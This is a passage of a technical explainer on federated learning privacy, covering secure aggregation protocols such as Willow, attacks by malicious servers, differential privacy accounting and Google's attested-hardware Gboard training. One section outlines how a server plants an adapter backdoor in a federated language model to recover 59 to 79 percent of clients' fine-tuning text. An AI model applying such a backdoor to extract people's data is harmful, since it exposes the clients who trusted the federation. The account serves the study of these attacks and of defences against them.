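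In Willow, which appeared at the cryptography conference CRYPTO in 2025, each client sends one message and can then leave. A small committee of *decryptors* does the rest, and its members can be phones. The same three values show how it works:

1. The committee publishes a public key and divides the matching private key among its members.
2. Each client picks a fresh random key and adds it to its value. With keys 40, 75 and 18, the clients get 52, 5 and 25 modulo 100.
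3. Each client encrypts its own key with the committee's public key and sends this along with the masked value.
4. The server adds up the masked values, which gives 82. It also adds up the encrypted keys, which homomorphic encryption allows.
5. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys, 133, or 33. The server subtracts it and gets 49.

If client 3 never reports, its value and its key are both missing from the totals. The server subtracts the 15 that the committee decrypts from its own total of 57 and gets 42, with no recovery step. In the real protocol, a short key protects a long update, so the committee's work does not depend on the size of the model.

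Adding encrypted keys allows a different attack. A client colluding with the server could add the encrypted keys of clients 1 and 2 and negate the sum without decrypting anything. If it submits the result as its own key, the first two keys cancel and the committee decrypts 18, client 3's key. Willow therefore requires each client to attach a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the client knows the key it encrypted without revealing that key. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in the original security argument. The proofs need a stronger property, which prevents an attacker from forging a proof even after seeing other clients' proofs.

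A malicious server could also present one client's key as the total and ask the committee to decrypt it. A second group, the *verifiers*, guards against this by checking that every contribution enters the total exactly once. They sign only one total, since two totals that differ by one client would expose that client.

The proofs are the main overhead. The server spends up to 407 milliseconds checking each client's proof, compared with about 2.5 milliseconds of computation per client in Flamingo, an earlier committee-based protocol. Bell-Clark and colleagues still estimate that the computation for a million clients, each sending 10 million numbers, would cost under 50 US cents. The verifiers' total work grows in proportion to the number of clients. WillowFold avoids this growth, and with 8 million clients its verifiers check one proof of less than 60 kilobytes in under a second.

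Willow requires clients to trust a committee rather than a register of one another's identities. A majority of the committee must not collude with the server. If the server's operator can fill the committee with its own machines, the privacy guarantee fails, so the method of choosing members matters as much as the cryptography.

*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) presents a rival protocol that has no set-up phase and in which clients and committee members each send one message per aggregation. *DisAgg* (2026) criticizes Willow for its additional phases and separate verifiers, and OPA for its heavy computation. In DisAgg's protocol, a small committee of clients does the adding.

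When several independent servers are available, simpler arithmetic is enough. A client can split 12 into two random-looking shares, 45 and 67, and send one to each server. The shares add up to 112, which becomes 12 when only the last two digits are kept. Each server adds up the shares it holds, and only the combined totals reveal the sum. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses this method on updates to which clients have already added noise. Clients are protected as long as one server is honest, but the round stops if any server fails.

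Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 that Google would use a one-message secure aggregation protocol, run inside attested hardware, for statistics from Android's SafetyCore, which supports safety features on phones. Google will use the statistics to measure how well classifiers work, not to train them.

### Getting past the sum

All these protocols hide individual updates from the server, but an attacker can still make the sum reveal information about them without breaking the cryptography.

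Secure aggregation does not protect a cohort of one, because the sum is that client's update. If two hospitals train together and each receives the new average, each can subtract its own share and obtain the other's update exactly. The guarantee has value only if the sum covers many honest clients. A server can also shrink a cohort by falsely reporting dropouts, but only down to the protocol's threshold. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 501, the sum still covers at least 501 clients. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) is therefore too pessimistic about this trick when it concludes that clients must trust either the server or a third party that checks it. The remedy for small cohorts is a minimum size that the client software enforces, so that the server cannot lower it.

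A large cohort does not protect a client if the server controls all the other members. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a server that puts its target in a round with fake clients that all send zeros. If clients 1 and 2 are fake, the sum is 0 + 0 + 7, which is client 3's update. Every client except the target must be fake, but this is feasible because fake clients are only software and the server chooses who takes part. The attack breaks the assumption that the other clients are real and independent. When clients share the task of adding noise, the fake ones can also omit their share.

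Bonawitz and colleagues use a public register in which every client records a signing key under its own identity, so that the server cannot impersonate clients. This protection depends on how well the register checks who joins. Four cancer centres know one another, but a phone cannot tell whether 6,499 other phones belong to real people. Willow, which has no register of clients, does not prevent the server from posing as clients, but proposes differential privacy to limit the harm.

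Comparing sums across rounds can also reveal a client's update. If the updates from clients 1, 2 and 3 add up to 49 in one round, and those from clients 1 and 2 add up to 42 in the next, then client 3's update was 7, provided the other two clients' updates have not changed. Secure aggregation protects individual updates within each aggregation, but not against comparisons between aggregations.

Lam and colleagues turned this into a practical attack, but in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) consider it effective only in a narrow setting. The server must send out the same model every round and know who took part, and clients must train on the same records each time. Random batches weaken the attack. Hospitals are more exposed than phones because phones seldom return for later rounds, but if the group never changes,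 the server learns nothing by subtracting one total from another. Clients can defend themselves by refusing a model they have already trained. A federation can also keep clients in fixed groups so that no two totals differ by one member, though adding noise gives more general protection.

In the most serious attacks, the server tampers with the model it sends to clients. In an attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends the real model to its target and a sabotaged one to everyone else. The sabotaged model contains neurons that always output zero, so its gradient is zero whatever the data. The sum is then exactly the target's gradient, however many clients take part. Secure aggregation protocols assume that an attacker cannot influence honest clients' inputs, but in federated learning the server supplies the model from which clients compute those inputs.

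Clients can notice a gradient of pure zeros and withdraw. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a version that is harder to detect, which zeroes the gradients of only two parameters of an image network in the other clients' models. In the target's model, those two parameters receive a gradient only if a chosen image is in the batch. For batches of up to 128 images, the server could tell with about 99% accuracy whether the image was there.

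Researchers have proposed two defences against a server that sends different models to different clients. Clients can sign and compare fingerprints of the models they received, which may require an extra exchange of messages. Alternatively, each pair of clients can derive its mask from both its shared secret and the model. If two honest clients hold different models, their masks no longer cancel and the server gets random numbers. This method needs no extra messages. Both defences need a trusted register of keys. Neither suits asynchronous training, which mixes model versions, and neither stops a server that sends the same altered model to everyone.

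A malicious server can also alter the model so that records stay separate within the sum. Addition mixes two clients' data only where both change the same number, so if a neuron responds to a single record, that record can be recovered from the total. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to federated language models with secure aggregation. The server alters an adapter beside the embedding layer to give each training record its own neuron, which trains at most once during the client's whole run. That single change survives even when the client uses Adam, a common optimiser that normally blends many steps together. The server divides the neuron's weight change by its bias change, as in the previous section, and translates the resulting embeddings back into text.

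Shi and colleagues recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning records, with their meaning largely intact, from BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. A later layer cancels the adapter's output, so the attack does not reduce the model's accuracy and cannot be detected that way. The server needs public text that resembles the client's data, and the federation has to accept an adapter that reads the embeddings directly. The attack works because adding updates together does not always blend them. Hospitals that fine-tune a shared model can therefore inspect the adapter's starting weights or refuse any adapter that reads the embeddings directly.

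## Differential privacy: limiting what the model reveals about one person

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the total and the finished model still depend on every client. *Differential privacy* (DP) limits how much one person can change the result, usually by adding random noise to it.

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that Ana's data is in only one of them. A randomised procedure $M$, such as a whole training run, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if for every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

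$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Under differential privacy, an attacker would be almost as likely to reach the same conclusion about a person from the model if that person's data had been left out of training. If $\delta$ is zero, including the data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows and however much computing power they have.

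An old survey technique satisfies the definition. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$. The researcher can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40% say yes, the true share is about 30%, because 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4.

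The $\delta$ allows rare exceptions, which can be severe. A program that publishes each person's complete record with probability $\delta$ satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. With ten million people and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it would expose about ten of them. Gaussian noise, which federated learning normally uses, does not fail this way, but a reported $\delta$ should still be far below one divided by the number of people.

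Any further computation on a private result keeps the guarantee, as long as it does not use the data again. A company can therefore copy a privately trained model to a billion phones without weakening the protection.

### One record or one person

The guarantee depends on what it means for two datasets to "differ in one person." In *record-level* DP, they differ in a single record, such as one message or one scan. In *user-level* DP, they differ in everything one user contributed.

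Record-level DP gives little protection to someone who types the same address in 50 messages. If each message has $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound for all 50 is $\varepsilon = 50$, which is no protection in practice. In *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) therefore advise user-level DP for models trained on people's emails, documents or text messages. On phones, the unit of protection is usually the device, so a person with a phone and a tablet counts as two units.

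When the clients are hospitals, a patient normally has records at only one or two of them, so protecting each patient makes sense if each hospital groups all of a patient's scans into one unit. Protecting the whole hospital as a single client would hide facts such as how common a diagnosis is there, but would require far more noise.

### Private federated averaging

User-level DP needs only a few changes to a round of federated averaging.

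1. Each client trains as usual and computes its change $\Delta$, the trained weights minus the weights it received.
2. The client *clips* the change to a maximum length $C$ by multiplying it by $\min(1, C/\lVert\Delta\rVert)$. The length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With $C = 1$, the change (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a change of length 0.5 stays as it is.
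3. The server adds up the clipped changes.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each weight's total. The number $\sigma$ is the *noise multiplier*.
5. The server divides by the number of clients and updates the model.
6. An *accountant*, a program that tracks privacy loss, adds this round to the running total.

Without clipping, a single client could shift the total by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its contribution. Clients usually have equal weight, because weighting by record count would let a client with many records exceed the limit. The number of local training steps does not affect the privacy accounting, since each client releases one clipped change per round.

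With $C = 1$, $\sigma = 5$ and 10,000 clients, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 5/10,000 = 0.0005 per weight. A keyboard model has about five million weights, so the full noise vector has a length of about 1.1, which is more than the maximum of 1 for any client's clipped change. Training still works because useful changes tend to point in the same direction from round to round. Over 100 rounds, a consistent change grows a hundredfold while the noise grows only tenfold.

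### Adding up the rounds

Each round reveals a little more about the clients that take part. *Zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced, makes this easy to track. It is based on the *privacy loss* $Z$, the natural logarithm of how much more likely the observed result is with Ana's data than without it. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if

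$$D_\alpha\bigl(M(D)\,\Vert\,M(D')\bigr) \le \rho\,\alpha \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 1,$$

where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Roughly, this keeps the privacy loss within a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. Large losses are then very unlikely:

$$\Pr[Z > \rho + \lambda] \le e^{-\lambda^2/4\rho} .$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the conversion to the older measure:

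$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Each round with independent Gaussian noise adds $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ to a participating client's total privacy loss bound. With $\sigma = 5$, each round adds 0.02, so the total reaches $\rho = 0.5$ after 25 rounds. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this converts to $\varepsilon = 0.5 + 2\sqrt{0.5 \times 13.8}$, or about 5.8. Converting each round separately and adding the epsilons would give 27, with a larger $\delta$.

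The conversion slightly overestimates $\varepsilon$, which is about 4.9 when calculated exactly for Gaussian noise. Privacy loss also adds up across models. If the same phones help train 20 such models, their total $\rho$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is about 33.

Reports of DP also need to specify how the two datasets differ. In the figures above, one dataset includes a client's contribution and the other omits it. Some researchers instead replace one client with another, which can shift the total by twice as much, for instance from +1 to −1, and makes $\rho$ four times as large. The same training run would have $\varepsilon = 5.8$ by the first definition and 12.5 by the second.

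### Who adds the noise

In the steps above, the server adds the noise, so it sees every update before the noise is added. This is called *central* DP, and it protects Ana from everyone who sees the models except the server's operator. In *local* DP, each client adds enough noise to its update to protect itself, then sends the noisy update. In *distributed* DP, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the noisy total. The table compares the three for 10,000 clients, a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier of 5.

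| | Noise per client | Noise in the total | Error of the average | Clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 5 | 0.0005 | the server |
| Local | 5 | 500 | 0.05 | nobody |
| Distributed | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0005 | the masking protocol and enough other clients |

Under local DP, the independent noise from 10,000 clients partly cancels, so the total noise is about 100 times one client's noise rather than 10,000 times. The error is still 100 times that of central DP, and local DP would need 100 million clients to match the error central DP reaches with 10,000.

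Distributed DP matches the accuracy of central DP without showing the server individual updates, but it depends on the other clients adding their noise. If 30% of them drop out, the noise in the total falls to 4.2 and the privacy loss $\rho$ rises by 43%, so clients must add somewhat more than their share from the start. The fake-client attack from the previous section increases the loss much more. If 9,999 of the clients are fake and add no noise, the target's update carries only its own noise of 0.05 and $\rho$ reaches 200 in one round, whereas the guarantee of local DP would still hold.

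Wei and colleagues, whose clients split their noisy updates among several servers, report much higher accuracy than with local DP alone.

Local DP suits hospitals better than phones, because a hospital can legitimately see its own patients' records and add noise for each patient while it trains. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to federations in which hospitals join at irregular times. Its guarantee covers one record and holds whatever the server does with the updates. Common methods of tracking privacy loss assume random batches of varying size, which made memory use swing between 7 and 21 gigabytes in one test and could exclude hospitals with modest hardware. The paper instead uses batches of fixed size and tracks each client's privacy loss separately. This requires more noise, but accuracy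 fell by only about 1%.

In a tiered federation, members of some regions can be better hidden than members of others. Suppose a national server sees only regional totals, and one region has 20 hospitals and another has one. For each total to carry noise with a standard deviation of 5, the lone hospital must add all of it, while each of the 20 needs to add only 1.1. Federations usually give every member the same noise, so the larger region's total carries noise of 22 instead of 5. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) presents a way to divide the noise according to each region's exposure. At $\varepsilon = 0.99$, this raised accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points on images and 12.2 on text, but there was no gain when the regions were equally exposed. The method assumes that the regional servers are trustworthy, since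 they see each hospital's own update with less noise than they would if every member added the same amount.

### Noise that cancels

In a data centre, the operator can add less noise for the same privacy guarantee by choosing records at random, because an attacker then doesn't know which records each step used. If each record has a probability $p$ of being in a step, the step's guarantee improves from $\varepsilon$ to $\ln(1 + p(e^\varepsilon - 1))$. With $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 0.0017. In one test on small images, cited by Pillutla and colleagues, random sampling raised accuracy by about 10 points at $\varepsilon \approx 7$.

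Federated learning on phones can't rely on this, because the server can choose only among the phones available at that moment, and nobody can verify that the cohort is a uniform random sample.

*Correlated noise* reduces the cost in another way. The model after any round is the starting model plus all the noisy updates so far, so the noise in the running total matters more than the noise in any one update. The server can therefore take back part of the noise it added earlier. In round $t$ it adds

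$$z_t - \lambda z_{t-1},$$

where $z_t$ is a fresh random draw and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the running total contains the latest draw in full but only 1% of each earlier one.

An observer who sees every version of the model can exploit the pattern in the noise, so the draws must be larger for the same guarantee. With $\lambda = 0.99$, 10,000 rounds and clients that join once, the draws must be about seven times as large. The noise in the final model nevertheless has a standard deviation only 10 times that of one round of independent noise, compared with 100 times if the server uses independent noise throughout. Pillutla and colleagues show the same trade-off in a 40-step example. Correlated noise raised the average error of single updates from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced the error of the running totals from 6.02 to 2.34.

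*Matrix factorisation* generalises this scheme. Let $G$ be the list of updates, one row per round, and let $A$ be a table of zeros and ones that turns updates into running totals. The server writes $A$ as a product $BC$ and releases

$$B(CG + Z) = A(G + C^{-1}Z),$$

where $Z$ is fresh independent noise. The table $C^{-1}$ determines how much of each earlier draw the server adds or takes back. Designers choose $B$ and $C$ to minimise the error for a given privacy cost, often restricting them to forms that need only a few stored noise vectors. Training with such noise is also called *DP-FTRL*, after an optimisation method named "follow the regularised leader".

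Choquette-Choo, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, proved that correlated noise has an advantage for linear regression and confirmed it in experiments with neural networks. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a test on small images in which correlated noise without random sampling beat independent noise with sampling at $\varepsilon$ of 3 or more.

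### How often a phone takes part, and how far apart

With independent noise, joining two rounds causes twice the privacy loss of joining one, regardless of timing. With correlated noise, the loss also depends on the gap between the rounds. In the example with $\lambda = 0.99$, a client's contribution to $CG$ shrinks by 1% each round. If the client joins again in the next round, the two contributions overlap almost completely and the privacy loss is 3.98 times that of one round. If it waits 500 rounds, the first contribution has nearly vanished and the loss is 2.01 times that of one round.

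The accountant therefore needs the largest number of rounds that any client joins and the smallest gap between two of those rounds. Phones can enforce a gap by recording when they last took part. Google's older system let a phone contribute only once every six days.

Daly and colleagues compare two systems for training an English keyboard model over 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each. In the older system, a phone could join up to eight rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. In the newer one, which collects the encrypted data before scheduling it, a phone could join up to three rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same privacy budget, a zCDP of 0.232, the noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

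The new limits follow from the number of phones. With each phone taking part once, the system had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds, so 5,000 rounds meant using some phones three times. Training slightly longer can therefore require much more noise if any phone has to take part once more.

Hospitals benefit least from correlated noise. Pillutla and colleagues prove that when every client joins every round, independent noise minimizes the worst error in the running totals.

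### Who loses accuracy

The number of clients largely determines how much DP reduces accuracy. At a noise multiplier of 5, the error of the average is 0.0005 for 10,000 phones and 0.25 for 20 hospitals, 500 times as large. Few small federations can therefore hide a whole hospital's contribution without losing too much accuracy. With enough phones, the loss can be hard to notice. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, Daly and colleagues cut the privacy budget to a third without a meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions.

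A model's average loss can hide how much clipping harms clients with unusual data. Suppose 90 clients have data that fit a weight of 0 and ten have data that fit a weight of 5, and each client's change is the difference between its optimum and the current weight. Without clipping, the model settles at 0.5, where 90 changes of 0.5 towards 0 balance ten changes of 4.5 towards 5. If the server clips every change to a length of 1, the ten unusual clients can contribute a total of only 10, and the model settles at 0.11. Even before the server adds any noise, clipping raises the loss of the unusual clients by about 18%, while the loss of the majority falls almost to zero.

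Noise also affects rare patterns more than common ones. In a round with noise of 5, a word used on 1,000 phones can change the total by up to 1,000, but a word used on two phones can change it by at most 2, so the model learns the rare word slowly, if at all. DP is partly meant to do this, because a model that quickly learned a word used on only two phones would reveal a good deal about their owners. The same protection also makes rare diseases harder to learn than common ones.

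*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that accuracy often falls for minority groups and for groups that a model easily confuses with others. Some systems automatically lower the clipping length during training, which can suppress these groups' updates even more. The paper proposes a minimum clipping length, which considerably improved accuracy for the worst-served class in its experiments. However, a longer clipping length needs proportionally more noise. Trying several lengths also uses privacy budget, unless developers can test them on public data.

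### Family facts and shared secrets

The guarantee applies to each person individually, so it is weaker for private facts that several people share. Bun and Steinke showed that if each person has a zCDP bound of $\rho$, the bound for a group of $k$ people is $k^2\rho$. Suppose five relatives all type about their family's hereditary illness. If each person has $\rho = 0.5$, the family's $\rho$ is 12.5, and $\varepsilon$ rises from 5.8 to 39. Giving the family the same protection as one person would take five times as much noise.

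This limit affects even people who opt out, because the unit of protection is the device that holds the data, not the person the data is about. If Ana turns training off but her four relatives keep writing about her diagnosis, their phones still contribute it.

DP gives no useful protection to a secret that many people know. If 500 employees type the same office wi-fi password, their combined contribution can reach 500 in a round with noise of 5, so the keyboard may learn the password like any other popular phrase and suggest it to strangers. Keeping such secrets out of the model requires other measures, such as excluding password fields and rare strings of digits before training starts.

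DP also doesn't hide patterns shared across a population. If a medical model learns that smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer, an insurer can use that finding against a smoker who never contributed a record. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) explains that DP limits the additional risk from taking part, not the risk from inferences based on general trends.

### What a large epsilon means

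A small $\varepsilon$ has an intuitive meaning, but a large one is hard to interpret. According to *Differential Privacy* (2014), at $\varepsilon = 20$ the definition limits a result's probability only if that probability would be below $e^{-20}$, or about one in 485 million, without Ana's data. In the studies of private federated learning that Wei and colleagues list, $\varepsilon$ ranges from 0.01 to 1,000.

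How much privacy a given $\varepsilon$ provides depends on the unit it covers. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists an $\varepsilon$ of 2.64 for Google's COVID-19 mobility reports, but that figure covers one user for one day. If the daily privacy losses simply add up, the total for one user over 30 days is about 79.

Such figures can be read as limits on how well an attacker could tell whether Ana took part. The attacker sees the result and accuses some people of having participated. For any given rate of false accusations, DP limits the share of real participants the attacker can identify. The table gives this limit for the training run with $\rho = 0.5$, calculated first directly from the Gaussian noise and then from the converted pair $\varepsilon = 5.8$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The last column is for the 2020 US census, which used zCDP and reported $\varepsilon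 = 19.61$.

| False accusations | Caught, from the noise itself | Caught, from $\varepsilon = 5.8$ | Caught, 2020 census, from zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at most 9% | at most 99.7% | at most 70% |
| 5% | at most 26% | at most 99.7% | at most 95% |
| 10% | at most 39% | at most 99.7% | at most 96% |

The converted figure makes the training run look almost unprotected, although its real guarantee is fairly strong. The census percentages follow from an analysis by Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, which proposes reporting the $\varepsilon$ that would give the same limit on an attacker at a stated false-accusation rate. For the census, this $\varepsilon$ is 4.25 at 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. These values are much lower than 19.61, but the table shows they still allow a very successful attack.

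*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends a different single number, $\mu$, the ratio of one client's maximum effect to the noise. For Gaussian noise $\mu = \sqrt{2\rho}$, so the training run has $\mu = 1$. Publishing the full curve of attack limits would lose no information, but the curve is harder to interpret and compare, as Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the official US guidance.

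All these limits describe the worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record. Real attackers usually know less, so a system with a large $\varepsilon$ may be hard to attack in practice, but the guarantee no longer shows that it is. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) criticises developers who use $\varepsilon$ values that sometimes exceed 50, describe their data as protected by DP and never test how much privacy remains. Such a test can reveal problems but cannot rule them out, because an attack that fails today may succeed with a better method or more outside information.

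## Training on encrypted data in attested hardware

Central differential privacy loses less accuracy than the alternatives, but its privacy guarantee holds only if the server's operator clips every update, adds the noise and discards the noiseless totals. Gboard's users had to trust Google to do this. By 2024 Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with DP guarantees, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that these guarantees assume a server that adds the noise honestly. With a lot of effort, a phone's owner could inspect the software on the phone, but not the software on the server.

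Distributed DP requires less trust in the server, and Google tried it for Android's text-selection feature. But the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and fake clients remained a threat. Google therefore turned to hardware that can prove which program it runs, first for collecting statistics in 2025 and then for training, with a system it announced on 2 October 2026.

### Protected machines and public records

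A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor shields from the computer's owner, operators and other users. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks other software from reading or changing it. Google's system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Without this protection, the *hypervisor*, the program that manages virtual machines, can read everything inside them. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the result as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, a chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

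Shielding alone does not help a user who cannot tell what is running behind the shield. *Remote attestation* supplies that information:

1. When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software. Changing one character of the program produces a completely different fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The signed statement also covers a public encryption key that the program has just generated.
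3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those it accepts.
4. If both are in order, the client encrypts its data with the public key. Only the program with that fingerprint holds the matching private key.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. To check that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it matches the program's fingerprint. Google publishes the code in a form that anyone can compile to get the same fingerprint.

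A company could still show auditors an acceptable program and send a different one to a few targeted phones. A *transparency log* guards against this. It is a public list to which its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter an entry without leaving evidence. The operator signs an *inclusion proof* for each entry, and phones reject any program that arrives without one, so even a program aimed at a single phone would have to appear on the list. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. The protection depends on that organisation guarding its signing key.

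A TEE does not guarantee any of this by itself. Meta's Papaya, for example, adds up updates in Intel's protected hardware, but according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), it does not let outsiders verify what the hardware does.

### From the phone to the finished model

In the older Gboard system, phones computed updates and the server added them up. In the newer one, phones upload encrypted training data, and protected machines do all the training. Daly and colleagues describe the newer process in their 2026 paper.

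1. A developer writes the training program in Python. Google embeds it in an *access policy*, which also lists the fingerprints of the software that may run it, and publishes the policy in the transparency log. In the example that the paper prints, the program stops with an error if its zCDP would exceed 0.58.
2. A phone with suitable data downloads the policy, together with a public key and an attestation from the *key management service*. This service is a group of TEEs that hold the decryption keys. The phone checks that the log contains both the service's software and the policy.
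3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy in a way that nobody can undo, and uploads the package to ordinary storage. Its part is then finished.
4. When enough uploads have arrived, Google starts a protected *root machine*, which attests itself to the key service. The service releases decryption keys only if the machine's software and program match the policy attached to the uploads.
5. The root machine checks the attestations of a set of protected *worker machines* and divides the computation among them. As few as 14 machines were enough to shorten the rounds considerably.
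6. In each round the program clips every phone's contribution, adds up the results and adds correlated noise (DP-FTRL).
7. The root machine releases the noised model. The key service records each release at the same moment, which also determines where a crashed run may resume.

The phone verifies only the key service. The key service verifies the root machine, and the root machine verifies the workers. Phones and training machines never need to be online together, so phones no longer wait for a cohort to form. Google's operators move encrypted files and start machines, but they don't need access to the files' contents.

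The key service keeps a list of past releases so that an operator cannot rerun a round to average out the noise. Averaging 100 runs of the same round, each with fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5, would reduce that standard deviation to 0.5. The service holds the list in the same protected memory as the decryption keys, so an operator who restarts the service to wipe the list also destroys the keys. Both survive the failure of individual machines because the others in the group hold copies.

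Fake clients are also much less useful to an attacker. Under distributed DP they can withhold their share of the noise, but here the program adds all of it, whoever the other clients are, so the target's privacy loss $\rho$ in the earlier example stays at 0.02 instead of reaching 200. An operator might instead submit Ana's upload 100 times, as if it came from 100 phones, which would multiply her influence by 100. Eichner and colleagues require the system to prevent this too.

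### Results on the Gboard keyboard

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese and an English language model. The table gives their figures and three derived from them: the average number of uses, $\varepsilon$, and the limit on an attacker.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| **Japanese model** | | |
| Contributors | 8.5 million phones over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads over about 6 days |
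| Average number of uses per contributor | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| **English model** | | |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same budget as $\varepsilon$, at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Participants an attacker can identify, with 1% false accusations | at most 12% | at most 5% |

The $\varepsilon$ values come from the conversion formula in the previous section. For example, the newer model's value is $0.215 + 2\sqrt{0.215 \times 23.03} = 4.7$.

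The newer system had about as many phones available for the Japanese model as the older system did, but the share that contributed rose from 24% to about half. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so phones rarely failed because someone unplugged them. Nearly all the available phones that did not upload in time had no suitable data.

This reduces participation bias but does not remove it. All 17.8 million uploads entered the training, whereas the older system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. But a phone still has to be charging and on wi-fi at some point during the six-day collection, so people who rarely have wi-fi are under-represented.

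The live test compared these two English models, with 3.5 million phones in each group, and found no meaningful change in typing speed or corrections. Both measures are averages over millions of users, so they would probably not reveal a drop in quality that affected only a few of them. Daly and colleagues also tried only one configuration per model.

The smaller privacy budget comes from the wider gaps between each phone's contributions, not from the hardware itself. Uploading raw data makes this schedule possible because the data, unlike model updates, do not become stale as the model changes.

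However, collection and training must both finish before the keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, the program has 24 days to produce all its results. Collecting for longer would bring in more phones but leave less time to train.

### Is it still federated learning?

The newer Gboard system does not fit the 2019 definition of federated learning in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, under which each client's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Google researchers had proposed a new definition in 2024, before they built the training system. It still describes several clients solving a machine-learning problem together, coordinated by a service provider, but it does not specify where their data is stored. Instead, a complete system should let clients keep full control over their data, which computations may use it, and how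 anonymous the results are.

The main argument for the change is that where data are kept is a poor measure of privacy. In the older system the data stayed on the phone, but the updates it sent could reveal them, and users could not check that the server protected those updates or added noise to the model. In the newer system the data leave the phone, but outsiders can read every program that may process them. Training on phones also limited the size of models. Daly and colleagues estimated in 2024 that phones could train models with at most 10 to 20 million weights, while many language models have billions.

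The strongest argument against this approach is that a breach could expose more. Someone who broke the older system's secure aggregation would obtain updates, from which they might be able to reconstruct text, whereas someone who broke the newer system's hardware protection would obtain the text itself. The encrypted data also remain in storage for days or weeks, although McMahan and colleagues wanted updates to be short-lived. An attacker who copied the stored files and later extracted the keys could read all of them at once.

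The wider definition also makes the term less precise. A hospital that uploaded encrypted records to a central database in protected hardware could qualify, which makes federated learning hard to distinguish from other confidential cloud computing. Many federations that fit the 2019 definition would count as incomplete because their members cannot verify what the server does. The researchers who proposed the wider definition work for the company that benefits from keeping the name.

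Daly and colleagues say that they did not mean to draw a hard line between what is and isn't federated learning, and that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy. Critics should agree with the second point. The practical risk is that people who have heard of federated learning still think of it as Google described it in 2017, as "keeping all the training data on device", which is not true of the newer system.

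### Attackers with access to the machine

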